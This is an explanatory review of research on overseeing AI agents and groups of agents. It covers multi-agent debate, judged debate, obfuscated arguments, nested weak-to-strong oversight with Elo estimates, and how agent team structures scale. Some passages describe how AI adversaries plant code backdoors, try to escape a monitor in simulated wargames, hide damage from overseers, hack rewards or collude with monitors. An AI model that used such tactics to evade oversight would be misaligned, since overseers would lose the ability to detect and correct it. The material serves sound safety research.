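
On average, three of the five answers are right. The tally for the right answer therefore grows from 3 to 6 while the total grows from 5 to 10, and the chance of being right is still 60%. A particular debate can go better or worse. If four agents happen to be right, everyone moves to 70%, and if only two are, everyone moves to 50%. But the gains and losses cancel out exactly. If the right answer has a share p of an agent's A points, and the agent reads N answers, then

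expected new share = (pA + pN) / (A + N) = p

This quantity is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value. More rounds of debate therefore don't change it on average.

Voting does become more accurate with more agents. If five agents are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 such agents is right 85% of the time. In the same model, one round of debate before the vote lowers the five agents' accuracy from 68% to 67%. By then they have all read the same five answers, so they tend to be wrong together, and their five votes are worth fewer than five independent ones.

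The result depends on step 2, where agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. Average accuracy will rise with each round if sound reasoning persuades other agents more often than unsound reasoning does, and fall if confident nonsense is more persuasive. The theorem therefore describes a debate in which correct answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones, and anyone who expects debate to beat voting has to explain why correct answers would be more persuasive. The proof also requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when they are connected in a line or a ring.

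In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round on most benchmarks. Formal logic was an exception, where the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. Accuracy also seems to have dropped earlier, during the first exchange, which the model doesn't predict. A Qwen agent working alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, but the five agents averaged only 54% in the first round of debate.

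Choi and colleagues also ran an artificial debate in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it. Average accuracy after five rounds was 83%, compared with 71% for an ordinary debate. No real system could do this, because it requires the answer key, and some of the gain comes from giving wrong agents more attempts. Still, the gap suggests that agents in ordinary debates often abandon right answers.

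### How often agents abandon a right answer

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten teams of agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared the accuracy of each team's vote before and after two rounds of debate on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. Many of the changes were small enough to be noise, but some were not. The accuracy of a team with one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40% to 28% on academic questions. For a team of three GPT-4o-mini agents, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on every benchmark.

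When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reduce the harmful changes.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports the same tendency in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which adopted the most common answer among their peers in up to 85.5% of cases. In the worst condition, groups lost so many right answers in discussion that their accuracy was 32 points lower than if they had recognised every right answer a member produced and used it to catch the error.

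Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite, with agents correcting a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoning a right one in 4.0%. Their pool included newer and stronger models, and Wynn and colleagues saw the largest losses in teams with weak members, so stronger agents may be harder to talk out of a right answer. Both results could also depend on the tasks. In both studies, a sizeable share of the changes were for the worse.

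In Ferreira and colleagues' study, ten mixed teams scored 84.6% before any discussion and 87.2% after one exchange, but further exchanges, up to five rounds, didn't improve their scores.

Adding debaters also increases the amount of reading. If every agent reads every other agent's answer, the total grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts could overflow the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in. In some seven-agent debates, more than 93% of the final answers were blank, and the scoring program marked them as wrong. Debate seemed to trail voting by 1.8 points, but the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers enlarged the window. In larger groups, Du and colleagues reduced the reading by having a model summarise the other agents' answers, but a summary can leave out the only correct answer.

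### Why a judge might need to check only one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

A board game illustrates the case for debate. If one player claims to have a winning position, a judge checking the claim directly would have to consider every possible reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. The judge can instead let two strong players play it out. The doubter picks the replies that are hardest to answer, the claimant answers them, and the judge only has to see who wins that one game.

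Irving and colleagues express this using complexity theory. A judge working directly can settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which is widely believed to be a much larger class and includes finding the winner in many board games. In a small test, the judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When debating agents chose six pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

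The same idea could let an overseer check very long pieces of work. Suppose an AI presents a calculation with a million steps.

1. It splits the calculation into ten parts and states the result of each.
2. The judge checks that the ten results combine to give the claimed total.
3. The opponent names one part that it considers wrong.
4. The first AI splits that part into ten, and the process repeats.

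After six splits, one step is left, and the judge checks it. If the claimed total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong at every stage, so an opponent that can find the wrong part each time will lead the judge to the error. If the total is right, the opponent's challenge will fail whichever part it picks. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as zooming in on a claim that is easy to verify.

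Few other methods of oversight would scale so well. A calculation with ten million steps needs only one more split, whereas a random sample of the steps would probably miss a single wrong one. If debate worked this way in practice, the detection rate would not depend on the length of the work, and the judge's effort would barely grow as the work got longer.

That happens only if the work breaks down into parts whose results the judge can combine, and the judge gets the last step right. The opponent must also be able to find the error, which it can't do in some arguments.

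### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a large number is prime. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. A dishonest debater can claim that a number that isn't prime is prime, and split this into many smaller claims, each that nothing in a particular range divides the number. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify which one, it would have to find a divisor, and that could take impossibly long for a large enough number.

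If a dishonest debater's argument has 100 parts and one is wrong, an opponent that has to guess which one will pick a sound part 99 times out of 100. The judge then checks that part, finds nothing wrong, and sides with the dishonest debater.

Theorists have since tried to reduce the computation an honest debater needs. In the original scheme, the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, 50 cubed is 125,000 steps, while 2 to the power of 50 is about a quadrillion.

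The same three researchers addressed obfuscated arguments in 2025. In prover-estimator debate, one debater splits the question into parts as before, but the other estimates the probability that each part is right and doesn't have to point to an error. If it can't tell which of 100 parts is wrong, it can give each of them 99%, which means it expects about one error in total. To show that these estimates are off, the first debater would have to tell the flawed part from the sound ones, and it can't do that either. Hiding the error therefore no longer gives the first debater an advantage. The researchers aim to mitigate the problem with this method, but the proof concerns idealised debaters, and experiments would have to test whether trained language models behave like them.

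### What judges do in experiments

Researchers usually compare judged debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Many of debate's early successes came from tests where the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues asked judges about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, a stronger model had the reverse effect, because judges agreed with it more often whether or not it was right.

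Kenton and colleagues (2024) then had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the judge could see all the relevant information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in both sets of experiments were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. That rule puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time.

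*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this handicap. A strong model proposed its own solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and the table shows how much the critic raised it.

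| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. Judges there accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic was present and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it, which suggests that adding a reviewer can make an overseer less careful.

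Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The experiment also tested fewer rounds, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, which takes less computation than a full debate.

People seem to gain from debate too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited 507 people as judges and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy was about 50%. The improvement is encouraging, but every question had only two possible answers, so the judges ended up not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

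Using more human judges helped somewhat. Panels that used a weighted vote went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not improve significantly, and debate had mixed effects on single AI judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. Wynn and colleagues saw the same pressure towards the majority in round-table debates.

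A judge's trust in the AI can also make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants knew that a GPT-4 model was usually but not always right. Some read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. This gave no overall advantage, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The model is now old, but people would have better reason to trust a more capable one, which might make the bias harder to overcome.

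Competition can also make the arguments worse. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested debate on finding mistakes in another model's work, a task close to ordinary oversight. They scored performance from 0 to 100, penalising missed mistakes more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82 alone, 56 when it judged a debate between a copy of itself and Llama-3.1-70B, and 25 when DeepSeek-R1 replaced Llama. Debaters misread the task's requirements, made overconfident claims, and misled the judge more as the rounds went on.

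Instructing the agents to supply missing evidence and concede good points raised the scores to 86 and 82. This beat GPT-4o-mini alone in one pairing but only matched it in the other. The pairing with Llama also beat repeated sampling from a single model using the same number of tokens. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also found that cooperation helped the weakest judge, by 6.3% on average, while two stronger judges did about 3% better with an ordinary debate.

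Training models through debate might make them argue more honestly. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues in which such training reduced reward hacking, but they also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### From two debaters to a thousand agents

A company could give each of a thousand agents its own critic and judge. The cost would grow in proportion to the work, and the detection rate would hold steady if the tasks stayed equally hard, so oversight would keep pace with the number of agents. This might be affordable, because a single critique seems to bring most of the benefit.

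But each of those debates would be about one agent's work. The coding agents that mixed up cents and dollars could both win their debates, and the shop would still charge the wrong amount. To catch this, a critic would have to find the conflict in the records of a thousand agents and then challenge the combined product. Splitting the dispute into ever smaller parts keeps the judge's task small but doesn't shorten the critic's search. That search grows with the size of the group, and may grow faster than the group does if the critic has to compare agents with one another.

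Some claims also don't break down into steps. A debater can refute "every line of this calculation is correct" by pointing to one bad line. But "these agents are not colluding" may depend on a pattern across hundreds of messages, each harmless on its own, in which case there is no single step to show the judge.

The experiments are far below this scale. Ferreira and colleagues' largest teams had seven members, the judged debates had two debaters, and all of them answered single questions. Most of the judged debates used two copies of one model, which is a convenient way to match the debaters' ability but means they may overlook the same error. If they do, a judge who relies on them to raise disputes will not learn of that error.

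## Weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones in several steps

A judge can oversee debaters somewhat stronger than itself, but presumably not ones that are much stronger. One proposed remedy is to work in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted model and checks the next, and so on up to a system that the first overseer could not have checked directly. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that people would then not have to rely on human supervision alone for systems with superhuman abilities.

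In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this process nested scalable oversight and try to estimate its chance of success. Earlier arguments for it had mostly been qualitative. Across four test games, the estimated success rate was below 52% when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer on a common scale of capability. That is far short of the standard for nuclear reactors, where US regulators expect the frequency of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.

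### Ratings for overseers and adversaries

The scale is the Elo system, best known from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. A player who leads by D points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games, 400 points 91%, and 800 points 99%.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the adversary trying to get past it, because a model that hides things well may be poor at spotting them. They had every overseer play every adversary and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. They measured general capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer.

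They expected a model's game rating to depend on its general capability in three stages. A model that is too weak to play sits on a low plateau. Above some threshold, its game rating rises in a straight line. Once it plays as well as the game allows, its rating levels off on a high plateau. If g is the model's general rating and the slope runs from g₁ to g₂, its game rating is

- E₁ when g is at or below g₁,
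- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂, and
- E₂ when g is at or above g₂.

The slope α is the number of game points that each extra point of general capability brings.

The researchers checked this shape with Counting-to-21, a relative of the game Nim. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then landing on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game. Weak models often broke the rules, play improved steadily among better models, and the best played perfectly, so all three stages appeared. A few results for the first player didn't fit, possibly because Arena ratings reflect how much people like a model's answers as well as its ability.

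### The four oversight games

Up to 14 models played each of the four games that stood in for real oversight.

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's rating as capability grows | Adversary's rating as capability grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret killer among them | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds of argument | Rises | Stays roughly level |
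| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a deliberately hidden fault | Rises | Rises faster, from a lower start |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Rises faster | Rises |

In Wargames, the monitor and the AI each send a third model a list of five actions per simulated month. The third model combines these actions into a story and decides who has won.

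In three of the games, the overseer gains more from extra capability than the adversary does, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, overseers started well ahead, but adversaries would eventually overtake them if the trends continued.

However, that trend does not show that stronger models hid their faults better. Each adversary had up to five tries at writing a backdoor, a change that let a program pass its usual tests but made it fail on one chosen input. Weaker models often couldn't do this, so they lost before the overseer had anything to detect. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but those were no more likely to escape detection than weaker models' backdoors.

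Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how well nested oversight would do in each game with the best number of steps. At a gap of 400 points, the success rate ranged from 9.4% in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate, with Mafia and Backdoor Code in between. Debate's rate is the highest largely because a judge who guesses is right half the time. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a blog post about the work, adds that success falls to almost nothing at gaps of around 1,000 points. Debate should be an exception, since its rate levels off near 50%.

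These figures are extrapolations. The strongest model had an Arena rating of 1377 and the weakest 1103, so no overseer faced an adversary more than 274 points ahead of it. The estimates for 400 and 1,000 points hold only if the straight lines continue well beyond the data and neither side reaches its plateau.

### Why several steps can beat one

This example uses invented numbers to show how nesting is supposed to help. Suppose the final system is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general capability adds one point to a model's rating as either overseer or adversary. Suppose also that the task favours the overseer, giving it a rating 800 points higher than that of an equally capable adversary.

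If the first overseer checks the final system directly, it is 1,200 − 800 = 400 points behind and succeeds about 9% of the time. With k equal steps, each overseer faces a system only 1,200/k points more capable than itself, so each step succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((1200/k − 800)/400))

Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is that probability raised to the power k.

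| Steps | Capability gap per step | Success of each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 2 | 600 | 76.0% | 58% |
| 3 | 400 | 90.9% | 75% |
| 5 | 240 | 96.2% | 82% |
| 7 | 171 | 97.4% | 83% |
| 20 | 60 | 98.6% | 76% |
| 100 | 12 | 98.9% | 34% |

The first few steps help a lot because they replace one contest the overseer would probably lose with several it should win. Further steps help less. Even against a system no more capable than itself, an overseer with an 800-point advantage loses about 1% of the time, so each step has at least about a 1% chance of failure, however small the capability gap. Beyond seven steps, the added risk of another contest outweighs the benefit of making each contest easier.

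The best number of steps also depends on how strongly the task favours the overseer. In this table, the gap stays at 1,200 points and only the overseer's advantage changes.

| Overseer's advantage at equal capability | Success in one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 400 | 1% | 6 | 19% |
| 800 | 9% | 7 | 83% |
| 1,200 | 50% | 7 | 98% |

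An overseer with no advantage is at best even with its adversary at every step, so splitting the gap into more steps only gives it more chances to lose. Engels and colleagues show that when the overseer has a large advantage, the best number of steps approaches the total gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, or one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,200 points, that is 6.9 steps.

In most of the actual games, the overseer's rating rose faster than the adversary's, so the overseer's advantage would grow at higher steps in the chain, and longer chains would work better as the total gap widened. But in Backdoor Code, the best number of steps was two at moderate gaps and fell back to one at large gaps, because adversaries near the top of the chain had the advantage.

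The second table suggests that a developer should put more effort into finding tasks that favour the overseer than into adding steps. Six or seven steps are about right over a wide range of advantages, but the success rate rises from 19% to 98% as the advantage grows. With seven steps, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would require an advantage of about 2,100 points. An overseer with that advantage would lose to an equally capable adversary roughly once in 180,000 contests.

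In practice, the available models also limit the number of steps. A seven-step chain needs six intermediate models, spaced fairly evenly between the first overseer and the final system. If a developer's models are 400 points apart, the chain can have at most three steps.

### When one level's failure affects the next

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps fail independently. Correlated errors weaken a group of reviewers who all check the same work, but they can help a chain in which every step has to succeed. If all seven steps in the illustration failed on exactly the same occasions, the chain would succeed 97% of the time instead of 83%.

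An inherited flaw would be much worse. Suppose each round of vetting misses a slight bias that makes the newly trusted model more lenient, so that the overseer's advantage falls by 100 points at every level. The seven-step chain would then succeed only about one time in five. Three steps would be best, with a success rate of 59%. Long chains therefore make sense only if each newly trusted model is as trustworthy as the one that vetted it.

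Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between steps could make errors better or worse. Their games covered only single steps, and no model that passed a test went on to oversee another, so the experiments did not measure whether flaws carry over from one step to the next.

In a survey of earlier results, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that planted backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models. If that holds more generally, flaws may be hardest to remove near the top of the chain, where the overseer is also most capable of hiding them. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor's value depends partly on its not colluding with the model it watches. A developer that builds each model from the one below may find it hard to rule out such collusion.

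### Does a more capable model make a better overseer?

Nested oversight relies on models getting better at oversight as they become more capable. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. A monitor had to distinguish agents that manipulated their scores from agents that had simply made mistakes, which is difficult because in both cases the score overstates the quality of the work. Rewriting the instructions for a small monitor with 8 billion parameters reduced missed exploits only while increasing false alarms, and no version met the researchers' standard. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, met it on the same inputs.

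The two monitors differed in more than capability, so capability alone may not explain why one did better. The better monitor noticed an unfamiliar exploit but didn't classify it as manipulation. An overseer could make the same mistake with a stronger model that had found a new way to cheat.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no such link with capability. Nine models acted as safety monitors on a task where a 20-line program could achieve the best possible accuracy. Even when the evidence was clearest, the models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of that accuracy, and the more capable ones did no better. Several of the most advanced models were among the worst because they gave the same verdict whatever the evidence showed. With only nine models, the experiment could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

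The same models scored nearly 100% once the researchers told them what to compare, so they evidently had the ability but needed the right instruction to use it. That is a problem for a chain of overseers, because someone has to know what each level should look for, and people may not know this for the upper levels.

Ratings from the four games may not carry over to real oversight for other reasons. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. They instructed models to deceive, but a model that learned deception in training might be more skilful or more persistent. A real overseer also has to work through long, messy records, and AI analysts made errors when investigating the Hugging Face incident.

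Recchia and colleagues found that participants gained little overall from hearing both sides of an argument, and they call for tests of whether oversight methods still work as problems get harder and models become more capable. Such a test of nested oversight would have to include gaps of at least 400 points and let each vetted model oversee the next.

### Several weak overseers at once

Research in 2026 has extended the approach more than it has repeated the four games. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) applies the idea of measuring the gap between two models' abilities to negotiations, and examines whether the stronger negotiator deceives the weaker one.

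*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the chain with a group of weak overseers that together restrain a stronger agent. One of the agent's possible actions is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or asking a person.

1. The agent scores each action by how much it wants to take it.
2. Every overseer gives each action a score of its own, which might reflect safety or whether the action stays within the task.
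3. For each action, a program adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from the ones they gave the cautious default. The total is the action's penalty.
4. The program multiplies the penalty by a caution setting, subtracts the result from the agent's score, and picks the action with the highest total.
5. If the action turns out to be harmful, the caution setting goes up. If not, it goes down a little.

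The adjustment sizes in step 5 determine the long-run rate of harm. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises the caution setting 19 times as much as one harmless action lowers it. The setting is therefore stable when one action in 20 does harm. If harm is more frequent, the setting rises until the agent mostly takes the default.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, with a strong agent that deliberately worked against its overseers. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that track unethical choices. In both tests, the violation rate was close to the target they had set.

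The mathematical guarantee holds even if the agent faces the worst possible sequence of situations, which makes it much stronger than anything the Elo model can provide. But it limits only the average rate of harm, and a 5% rate is not reassuring if one harmful action could be irreversible. The caution setting also rises only when somebody recognises that an action did harm. If an agent hides the damage, the program counts the action as harmless and lowers the caution setting.

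### One opponent at a time

None of this work measures what happens as the number of agents under oversight grows. Engels and colleagues varied how capable the two sides were and calculated the effect of adding levels, but each contest involved a single deception. The game Mafia comes closest to group oversight, but the group is made up of overseers, with five villagers always facing one killer. The researchers suggest adding more killers to simulate collusion, which would be a step towards testing oversight of a group.

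They do consider what happens when a developer repeats the whole chain for each new generation of models. If one failure means permanent loss of control, the chances of success multiply again across generations. With an 83% chance of success per generation, the chance of still being in control after four generations is 48%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for larger groups. Suppose an overseer has a separate contest with each of n agents, all as capable as itself, and its chance of losing any of them must stay at 2%. The overseer needs an advantage of about 1,080 points for ten agents, 1,480 for a hundred and 1,880 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the group adds about 400 points because the overseer's chance of losing each contest must fall to a tenth of what it was.

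A developer could avoid most of those contests by vetting one model thoroughly and running a thousand copies of it. The vetting required would not grow with the group, but the copies would share any flaw the overseer missed, and they could still fail as a group.

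## A controlled comparison of ways to organize agent teams

A developer who runs many copies of one vetted model still has to decide which agent assigns the work, which agents talk to one another, and which, if any, checks the result. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared five such arrangements in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one of six sets of test tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

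### Five structures for the same job

Suppose a client asks whether to buy a company, and the answer depends on the company's revenue, debts and lawsuits.

- **Single agent.** One agent looks into all three topics in turn and writes the answer.
- **Independent.** Three agents take one topic each and never communicate. A program pastes their findings together without comparing them.
- **Decentralized.** Three agents send one another their findings and discuss them over several rounds until they settle on an answer. The agent studying debts might notice that the interest payments exceed the revenue another agent has reported.
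- **Centralized.** An orchestrator gives each worker a topic, reads what comes back, and can ask for more work before it writes the answer. The workers communicate only with the orchestrator.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also message one another.

The standard teams had three workers, with the same tools and task instructions as the single agent. Kim and colleagues say they also matched the token budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the match seems to have been loose. Single agents and centralized teams both solved about 46% of tasks, but single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. This implies that the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), whose *PACE* method compares agent systems at equal cost, classes the match as approximate because the study capped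 only the number of steps.

### Where teams helped and where they hurt

The table gives average success rates across models. Figures marked "about" come from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
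| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralized, 27.8% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |

Teams did far better on financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read company filings while another searches the news and a third assesses operations. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item in three turns. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, had another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the crafting to a third. The team spent much of its budget on messages, although the job needed almost no communication.

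Averaged across all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The software and command-line results are the least certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so its success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

The most robust finding is that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of 16 cases from the software and command-line tasks. The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites several other studies in which the benefit of teams shrank as models improved. When a single agent already does well, splitting its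 work among several agents usually doesn't improve accuracy, and it gives an overseer more transcripts to read.

### How the number of turns grows

Kim and colleagues counted turns, each one round of reasoning and response. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, independent teams 11.4, decentralized teams 26.1, centralized teams 27.7, and hybrid teams 44.3. Hybrid teams took 6.2 times as many turns as single agents but solved slightly fewer tasks.

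The researchers fitted a curve relating the total number of turns, T, to the number of agents, n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

With an exponent of 1.724, doubling a large team multiplies its turns by about 3.3. An exponent of 1 would roughly double the turns, and an exponent of 2 would roughly quadruple them, as happens to the number of possible pairs of agents.

| Agents | Total turns | Turns per agent |
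|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 8 |
| 10 | 157 | 16 |
| 100 | 7,700 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 405,000 | 405 |

If the curve held at these sizes, an overseer that read every turn would have about 50 times as much to read per agent in a group of a thousand as in a group of three. The computing used for monitoring could still stay in proportion to the agents' own, because the agents would be using more too. But each finished task would take much more computing to produce and to check.

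The last two rows are extreme extrapolations. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve to the average for each structure, and the standard teams had at most four agents. The curve gives 24 turns for three agents, but teams of three averaged 11 turns when independent and 26 when decentralized. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from structure, since the larger teams also had an orchestrator.

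Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is spread too thin beyond three or four agents. Their own tests of larger teams support this less clearly, because teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents out of a maximum of nine. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent on web development was lowest at around eight agents and then rose. *MonoScale* (2026) reports that accuracy on hard exam questions rose from 19.9% to 23.4% when a group grew from 10 to 20 workers, but the new workers ran on a strong model, which may explain the gain.

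How much each agent reads may matter more than the number of agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested groups of up to 128 agents that publish messages for others to use. As groups grew, performance kept improving when the researchers limited how much each agent read, while rival designs with unlimited reading levelled off or got worse. The exponent of 1.724 probably describes teams that communicate in the ways Kim and colleagues tested, and the exponent for other designs could be much lower.

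### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The study is best known for its error amplification factors, which are 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized, relative to 1 for a single agent. The Google blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. InfoQ (2026) repeated that independent agents can amplify errors up to about 17 times. However, the teams of independent agents did not fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

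The current version of the study defines two kinds of error amplification:

- **Task-level amplification** is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Across all the tasks, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, which gives a ratio of 1.18.
- **Trace-level amplification** is an estimate of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts. The figure of 17.2 is of this kind.

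The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure probabilities. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, proves a more general limit. Suppose each of n workers makes an error with probability p, a single error makes the combined result wrong, and nobody checks the work. The formula for escaped errors, with a detection rate of zero, then gives the team's chance of failure. That chance is at most np, the sum of the workers' error probabilities, so the team fails at most n times as often as a single agent.

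For three workers, the limit is 3. In Banu's example, three coding agents each have a 10% chance of error, so the team fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent. A central reviewer that catches a share d of the errors lowers the limit to n(1 − d). If the reviewer catches half of them, the team fails about 14.3% of the time, or 1.43 times as often as one agent.

All four published factors are above the limit for a team of three or four. A team could exceed Banu's limit if its workers made more errors than an agent working alone, for example because each had less time, but its factor still couldn't exceed 1.87 on these tasks.

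Comparing two of the factors also doesn't show that the orchestrator caught about three-quarters of the errors, even though 17.2 is 3.9 times 4.4. The figures are easy to misread. Banu warns against using them to estimate a detection rate, but still wrongly describes them as ratios of error rates.

The figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Independent agents never communicate, and Kim and colleagues attribute no coordination failures to them in their count of error types. These agents also took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

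The error amplification factor did little to predict how well a team would do. In the study's regression of success rates on properties of the model, task and team, its coefficient was 0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.074, p = 0.658), which is not distinguishable from zero. A separate term did suggest that amplification mattered more on tasks where single agents did well (p = 0.022). But each structure has one amplification value that applies to all six sets of tasks, so the regression had only five amplification values and could hardly separate their effect from that of other differences between the structures.

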